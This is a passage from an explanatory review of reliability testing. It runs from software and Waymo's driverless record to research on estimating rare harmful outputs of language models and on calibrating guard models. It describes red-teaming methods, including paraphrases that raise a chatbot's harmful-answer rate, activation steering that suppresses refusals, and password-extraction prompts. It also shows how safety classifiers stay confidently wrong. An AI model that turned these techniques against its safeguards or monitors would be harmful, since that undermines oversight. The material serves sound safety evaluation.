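Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures in testing, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so part of the evidence from earlier testing no longer applies.

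### Evidence from outside the test

Nobody starts from complete ignorance, because engineers know how they built the system and how similar ones have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but show that if an observer is to justify an even bet on a million hours without failure after a test of only a thousand, they must in effect have believed in the million hours before the test began.

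A developer's track record rarely supports such a strong belief. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will not succeed. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure resemblance.

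A developer can also use the system's design to argue that it is safe. A mathematical proof can cover cases that no test includes, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Another option is redundancy, because two independent safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together once in a million. However, when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the combined reliability was much lower than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Two guard models trained on similar data could have the same weakness.

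A more modest approach is to design the rest of the system so that the software needn't be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, since by the rule of three it takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

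Finally, a developer can release a system in stages and learn from its use. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that regulators could set less strict requirements at first. Regulators would then be deciding openly how much risk society accepts, instead of stretching the technical evidence to justify their decision. Littlewood and Strigini also said that their argument doesn't set one numerical limit for all software. What testers can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

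### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Driverless cars have gone through this process in public. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

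without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they are safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show with the same confidence that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human one.

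On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected to Kalra and Paddock's assumption of 100 cars. He took another figure from their paper, the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%, and calculated that 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use, and the people around the cars bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

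By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates imply about 180 such crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, a gap far too large to be chance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, they imply about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The record is much less informative about deaths alone. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum for showing that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

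An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar difference over a shorter distance, about 50 million driverless miles. The injury-crash rate was 81% below that of human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

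### The closed lanes

Waymo began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July with updated software.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, and said the Route 101 incidents involved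 no injuries or collisions.

The ban is consistent with the crash record, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets and excludes freeways. A car can be much safer than a person at city junctions and still fail to handle a closed freeway lane. Such failures are also more dangerous at freeway speeds. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* explains that braking usually gets a car out of a confusing situation at city speeds, but at 100 km/h the car takes much longer to stop.

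The crash record also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives through a closure and narrowly misses a worker. Clubic reports 11 incidents since October 1 in which Waymo cars used lanes closed for roadworks. Even if none of them hurt anyone, with so few trials the chance of an injury in each incident could still be as high as 24%, the solution to (1 − *p*)^11 = 0.05.

The incidents are also not independent. Unlike human drivers, who make their own mistakes, cars with the same software share a blind spot, which may be why three of them entered the same closure. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car specialist whose views Clubic summarises, thinks the cause is Waymo's move to an AI system that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. He thinks such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual context, such as a gap between two traffic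 cones. If he is right, the car makes the same kind of mistake as the programmer who approved the push to a public repository.

Staged release exposed the problem but did not ensure that the fixes worked. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Three of the 11 incidents Clubic counted happened on November 9, three days after Waymo had tried to prevent such incidents by changing where its cars could drive.

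California will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. If its cars encountered 3,000 closures in supervised testing and tried to enter none, the rule of three would put the rate of attempted entries below one in a thousand, provided the closures were independent and typical of those on the road. After a significant change to the software, Waymo could no longer rely on that count alone.

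## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of the rate itself. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that plain sampling can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it nearly always returns zero for both. For example, a tester who samples a million answers will almost certainly see no failures, whether the model fails once in ten billion answers or is ten billion times safer than that.

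Estimating a failure rate *p* by plain sampling gives a typical relative error of about 1/√(*np*), where *n* is the number of samples, so reducing the error to 10% takes 100/*p* samples. For a one-in-a-billion failure, that means 100 billion answers, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

A failure can be rare because few queries trigger it, or because a given query triggers it in only a few of the model's possible answers. Testers who take one answer per query miss most failures of the second kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to five chatbots. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each query, it gave at least one harmful answer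 to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with single answers but 63.9% with repeated sampling, a difference between the two models that the single-answer test did not show.

Researchers can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in testing in two main ways. They can extrapolate from near misses, or they can make failures more common in testing and then adjust the estimate to account for the increase.

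### Extrapolating from near misses

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use it to measure how close each test query came to causing a failure. Two queries can both produce refusals even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other one in ten. The researchers forecast rare failures from how quickly the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

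Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, while the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. If each tenfold increase in queries multiplied the probability by 100, the worst query in 100,000 would have a probability of 1, and the worst in a million would have an impossible probability of 100. Jones and colleagues instead assume that −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor. In this example, it falls by a third, from 6 to 4 (in base 10), so the forecast reduces it by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries.

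| Share of queries | −log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6 | 0.0001% | Test |
| Top 0.1% | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the harmful behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though no group in the test produced it more than about 0.01% of the time.

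To fit this pattern to real data, the researchers give each query the score

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

Multiplying −log *p* by a constant adds a constant to *ψ*, so the assumed pattern becomes a straight line. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then for high scores

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the point where *S* equals 1/*n*. One query in *n* should exceed the score at that point. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three families of distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail that fits such a line. Whether a model's scores belong to that family has to be tested by experiment.

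The same line also gives the chance that at least one of *n* answers shows the behaviour. This chance can be high even if every query looks nearly harmless, because small risks add up over many queries, as they do over the steps of a long agent session.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper.

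The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. This difference matters because a developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could release an unsafe model.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

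To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Sampling measures something closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes at least a million answers and still can't measure a probability of one in a million for a single query.

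### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare failure with far fewer answers than testing the model directly. The tester samples answers from a less safe version of the model, which fails often, and gives each failure a weight that reflects how much less likely the original model is to produce it.

For example, suppose a chatbot has two harmful answers to a query. It gives answer A two times in a million and answer B eight times in a million, so its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A less safe version gives A 10% of the time and B 40% of the time. Each A then gets a weight of 0.000002/0.1 = 0.00002, and each B gets a weight of 0.000008/0.4, which is also 0.00002. Of 100 answers from the less safe version, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is

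50 × 0.00002 / 100 = 0.00001,

which is correct. Its typical error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need ten million answers to be as precise.

In general, if *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the less safe version's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *N* answers is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *h*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

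This gives the right result on average, provided the less safe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. But a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the less safe version gives A 49.99% of the time and B only 0.01%. It fails just as often as before, but 99% of samples of 100 answers contain no B, and the estimate is then about two in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1% of samples, one B appears with a weight of 0.08, and the estimate is about 80 times the true rate.

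The tester has no warning of this, because in a sample without B, every harmful answer has the same small weight, as in a good estimate. Yang and colleagues stress that stable weights can't show that a sample has covered every way a model might fail, because the missing failures are the ones whose weights would be large.

### From small models to chatbots

In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center applied importance sampling to rare inputs. They used language models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input would make the model output a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

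Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that don't search for failures. These methods fit a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and calculate how often that distribution would produce the token that counts as a failure. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

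Angell and colleagues instead hold the query fixed and estimate how often the answer is harmful. They create the less safe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They then bring this version closer to the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few words. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

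They also used the method to study wording, by having another model paraphrase each harmful question 25 times without trying to get around the chatbot's safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A low estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence about how the chatbot will respond when the next person asks the same thing in different words. The smallest estimates are less certain than the others, because the researchers checked the method against 10,000 plain samples per question, too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

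These estimates could replace the fixed sentence that Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts did well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the queries in the 70% were rewordings of questions already in the 30%.

### Reaching one in a billion

Iterative Unalignment, a method Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a copy of the model to fail more often. A penalty during training keeps the copy close to the original, so that it doesn't produce one easily found failure repeatedly and miss the rest. The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For the best-verified events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more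 than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used to train the copy.

Most of these events were the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in the output. The researchers could easily calculate the true probability of such an event and train the copy to make that token more likely. Real failures seldom come with such a clear training signal. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, a tester might train the copy to issue more delete commands. Yang and colleagues explain that a signal broader than the failure mostly wastes samples, but one that leaves out some kinds of failure can make the estimate much too low.

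In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model fails by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a copy that no longer refuses requests, and blend the two models' scores for each possible next word using a setting *α*, which runs from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several settings where compliance is common enough to observe, then extend the trend to *α* = 1. For instance, if compliance fell from 10% at *α* = 0.6 to 1% at *α* = 0.7, a straight line on a logarithmic scale would give an estimate of one in 100,000 for the original.

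The researchers measured the 30-fold saving on ranking requests, not on estimating a probability. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to pick out the ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method ranked the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison they sampled from the unsafe copy without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues make. They tested only one small model. Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight beyond the last point they can measure, whereas importance sampling is correct on average.

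### Following the promising answers

Splitting breaks an unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a probability of one in a billion might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. A tester who copies the samples that pass each step can estimate all nine chances and multiply them to estimate the probability of the event.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applies a related idea to answers that a model is still writing. The method doesn't need a less safe version of the model, because every word comes from the original. At regular checkpoints, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some in the others.

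Suppose a tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%, and after a few words four of them look more likely than the rest to end in harm. The method might continue 50 copies of those four and 50 of the remaining 96. The 50 copies share the four answers' total weight of 4%, so each has a weight of 0.08%. The other 50 share 96%, or 1.92% each. If five of the copies end in a harmful answer and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.08% = 0.4%.

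Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, but a poor grouping makes it less precise, sometimes much less. In one experiment, the failure was a toxic continuation of a children's story, which a small model produced with a probability of about one in 80,000. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by a toxicity classifier's score was 0.38 times as efficient, probably because the first few words of a story seldom reveal how it will end. The best version grouped answers by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later, and was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling.

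Even this best version's estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation over 40 runs of about 1.5 times their average. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method varied more, which implies that it was only about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling on this task. It had been far more efficient than plain sampling on the chatbots, so these gains depend on the model and the failure. Liu and colleagues also compare each method's average with a reference value, but that value comes from only about 13 toxic stories, so its error is around 28%.

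On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best version's average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Each average comes from only five runs. The failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so plain sampling with the same number of answers would also have found some.

Splitting has its clearest advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In another story experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so more stories counted as failures. Splitting's estimates from the old samples were off by 1% to 14% at the lowest threshold. The two methods that target a particular failure, including Angell and colleagues' method, gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples were concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

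### What counts as a good estimate

Squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, does not work for comparing these methods on tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸ and an estimate of one in a million has a squared error of about 10⁻¹². Both are negligible next to the errors on more common failures. Dividing the error by the true rate before squaring it fixes the scale but penalizes overestimates far more than underestimates. The penalty is 81 for an estimate ten times too high and 9,801 for one a hundred times too high, but only 1 for an estimate of zero. A method that always estimated zero would therefore score better than one that was usually within a factor of ten.

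Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q*:

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test. But an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, and methods that search for failures often return zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not know those probabilities.

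In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that stays finite at zero:

∫ (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *q*.

The small number *ε* prevents division by zero, and *α* sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When *α* is above about 1.5, the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same ratio, and when *α* is lower, it penalizes them less. With *ε* = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss at *α* = 2 and half the squared error at *α* = 0. For any choice of these values, reporting one's true best estimate minimizes the expected loss.

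The choice of *α* can change which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method, which works on a model's internal activations, with one of Wu and Hilton's methods, which extrapolates from those activations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting scored better on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that method, but someone deciding which of a hundred possible failures to investigate first would probably want the less biased estimate.

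### When the test set lacks the dangerous kind of query

All of these scores require a known true rate. In practice a developer has only the forecast, and the forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of query that users will send.

In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 was 1.7%. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that produces a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and their existence can't be inferred from the other queries. Among 100,000 queries in use there would be about ten, so the true worst case would be 50%, about 30 times the forecast.

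Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the error of the forecasting method that Jones and colleagues use. They show that the forecast minus the actual highest score is approximately

*T* + *C* − *G*.

*T* is noise from fitting a line to a few test queries. It usually makes the forecast too high, because the top scores in a test tend to be rarer than the fit assumes, so the line rises too steeply. *C* comes from any curve in the true pattern and can raise or lower the forecast. *G* is the effect of a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test missed, and it always lowers the forecast. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes the usual bias towards high forecasts as favourable to safety, but a large *G* can outweigh that bias.

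Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only 34% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that a single model wrote all their queries about each substance from the same instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than messages from real users.

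Importance sampling on a fixed set of queries has the same limitation, since it can make rare answers more common but can't add missing queries. Searching for dangerous inputs may find some of the missing kinds of queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test.

### Training a model to fail predictably

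If common queries carry no information about the dangerous ones, no forecasting method can recover it from them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they randomly divide a large set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and compare them with the actual scores. The forecastability loss is the weighted sum of the squared differences,

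*w*₁(forecast₁ − actual₁)² + *w*₂(forecast₂ − actual₂)² + …,

over the highest-scoring deployment queries. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

A model could meet this objective by becoming more dangerous, because a forecast of frequent failure is accurate if the model fails often. In one early experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The researchers' main remedy is to use only corrections that would lower a query's risk score. An update can still raise some scores because all the queries share one model, so the researchers also measure the risk directly.

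One test of the method used a language model that had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of each set, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to lower the risk reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, although both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

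The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, the new training reduced the error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training. It did better only after the researchers added a simple correction to both forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic WildChat messages, the first attempts at the new training ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal, reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of messages.

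The method also needs training sets large enough to contain the rare kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on new passwords, grid layouts and messages, but only of kinds that had appeared in training. A developer who has no examples of a dangerous kind of query can't use this training to make the forecast account for it.

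## Does a system's own confidence show where it is wrong?

Most classifiers and language models can attach a confidence score to each verdict. Checking only the low-scoring cases would catch some mistakes but miss others, because a model that has learned a shortcut can give a wrong verdict a very high score.

### What calibration measures

A guard is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the commands it scores as 99% safe, 99% should be safe. A reliability table checks this by grouping cases with the same score. The table below uses invented numbers.

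| Score (chance that the command is safe) | Commands | Actually safe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

This guard is perfectly calibrated. But suppose 200 of the 10,000 commands in the top row push code to an outside repository, and only 120 of those are safe. The row is still 99% safe overall, because 9,780 of the other 9,800 commands are safe. The pushes also score 99%, but only 60% of them are safe. Someone who checked every command scored 90% or lower would find 160 of the 260 dangerous commands, and 80 of the 100 dangerous commands they missed would be pushes.

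A guard can also be calibrated without distinguishing safe commands from unsafe ones. If it gave all 11,200 commands a score of 97.7%, the score would match the overall share of safe commands but wouldn't show which ones were unsafe.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = the sum over groups of (*nₖ*/*N*) × |accuracy*ₖ* − confidence*ₖ*|.

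It is zero for the table above, despite the 39-point gap for pushes.

Real guards are not calibrated even on average. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public data sets. They computed each guard's confidence from the probabilities it gave to words such as "safe" and "unsafe". Several guards were 90% to 100% confident in most of their verdicts. The lowest average calibration error of any guard was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses.

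A large calibration error can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, the guard WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, but had a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so most of the calibration error must have come from confidence scores that were too low.

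Liu and colleagues reduced the error on responses by using temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. But the scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't separate the dangerous pushes from safe commands with the same score.

### Errors that come with high confidence

Gorbett and Jana explain in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) that a model may be wrong because it is unsure of the answer, or wrong despite being certain. An unsure model usually spreads its probability over several answers, and its low confidence is a useful warning. When a model is certain but wrong, its confidence looks the same as it does for a correct answer.

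Shortcuts produce the second kind of error. A classifier that relies on a cue that is right 99.9% of the time will call a dangerous case safe with 99.9% confidence if the case has the cue for "safe". This confidence may be calibrated, since only one such verdict in a thousand is wrong, but it measures how reliable the cue is in general, not whether the cue is wrong in this case.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether a model's confidence shows where it is wrong, using 20,000 invented people. They linked surnames to facts such as birth city and varied the probability that the surname determined the fact. They then trained small language models on some of the people and tried to detect false answers about the others. Detectors based on confidence or on the models' hidden states became much less accurate as the link grew stronger. Training the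 models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models a tenth of that size.

They also proved a version of this result for a simplified setting. Each case has a label of +1 or −1, and in some regions a pattern gives the right label 99% of the time. The average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the direction of the pattern. With enough data, a model that generalises well outputs about 0.98 in that direction for new cases in the region, including the exceptions. If the system treats the size of the output as confidence and flags cases that fall below a threshold, a threshold under 0.98 will miss the exceptions, and a higher one will flag the correct answers too.

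Larger models showed a similar pattern on factual questions. GPT-5 and other models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For two open models, most detectors were barely better than chance on the most closely linked names. Shared articles are only a rough measure of a shortcut, though, because names can also appear together when they have a real connection.

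How a model's confidence changes as it reasons may reveal more than its final confidence. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found that confidence tended to be high from the start when a model took a shortcut and to rise gradually when it reasoned properly. But no measure of confidence worked consistently for every kind of shortcut, and the models' reports of their confidence were highly unreliable.

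### A classifier that fails but stays confident

Some safety classifiers read an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. When a developer updates the language model, its embeddings change, and a classifier trained on the old ones may stop working.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained simple classifiers (logistic regression) to recognise toxic comments, then added artificial noise to the embeddings. The AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Predictions with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

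The classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. It can be confident when it is wrong because its confidence depends on how far that sum is from zero. A sum of +3 might mean "toxic" with 95% confidence. If noise changes it to −3, the classifier calls the comment harmless with the same confidence. Someone monitoring only average confidence would see a modest drop even though the verdicts had become worthless. Checking a set of labelled comments after each update would reveal the failure.

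The study does not show that real updates cause such a collapse. The damaging shift is about one degree, as the paper says, only if it is in a single fixed direction. Random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues say it is still an open question how large the shifts in real updates are and whether other kinds of classifier are as fragile.

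### Recognising that information is missing

Sometimes a system should abstain, which means declining to give a verdict and passing the case to someone or something else. It might abstain because its confidence is low, but it should also abstain when it lacks a fact that decides the answer.

*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested this with 298 scenarios about development boards, which are small circuit boards for building electronic devices. The models had to label each operation "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient-info". For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for the Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts on the relevant pin, but not for the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010, whose limit is 5.5 volts. Gemma-3-12B labelled both connections safe even though the prompt included the limits.

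In 41 scenarios (13.8%), the description left out a value that the model needed in order to decide. Even when given the board's rules and told to reason step by step, the six models answered "insufficient-info" in only 0.3% to 4.0% of all scenarios. The highest rate is about 12 answers, so no model could have recognised even a third of the 41 cases. Gemma-3-12B, which had the best overall accuracy (69.1%), recognised eight of them. All six models got the same 27 scenarios wrong, and 26 of those lacked information.

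The models had between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But they show that a model given the option to abstain may not use it. To abstain when it should, the model has to identify which fact matters and detect that it is missing, and a model that classifies the operation by how it looks may do neither.

### Answering only the confident cases

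Selective prediction is the standard way to build abstention into a system. One function gives the verdict, and another, *g*, decides whether to answer (*g* = 1) or abstain (*g* = 0), usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines two quantities:

coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

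selective risk = the average loss on cases where *g*(*x*) = 1.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, the risk as well. The risk–coverage curve plots the two at every threshold. In the reliability table, calling all 11,200 commands safe gives a risk of 2.3%. Abstaining on every command that scores below 99% reduces coverage to 89% and the risk to 1%. No threshold can reduce the risk further without abstaining on everything, and the risk for the pushes is still 40%.

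The curve itself guarantees nothing about new cases. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced a method in 2017 that chooses which cases a deep neural network rejects, so that the risk stays below a target with high probability.

How much selective prediction helps depends on the confidence score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-7B checked its own answers to a set of science questions. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 27.1% when the score came from this check and 36.9% when the score was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. With the error rate held at 10%, it could answer 46.3% of the questions using the check and 0.9% using log-probability. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the check lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%. It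 may have helped less there because a model might repeat misconceptions confidently.

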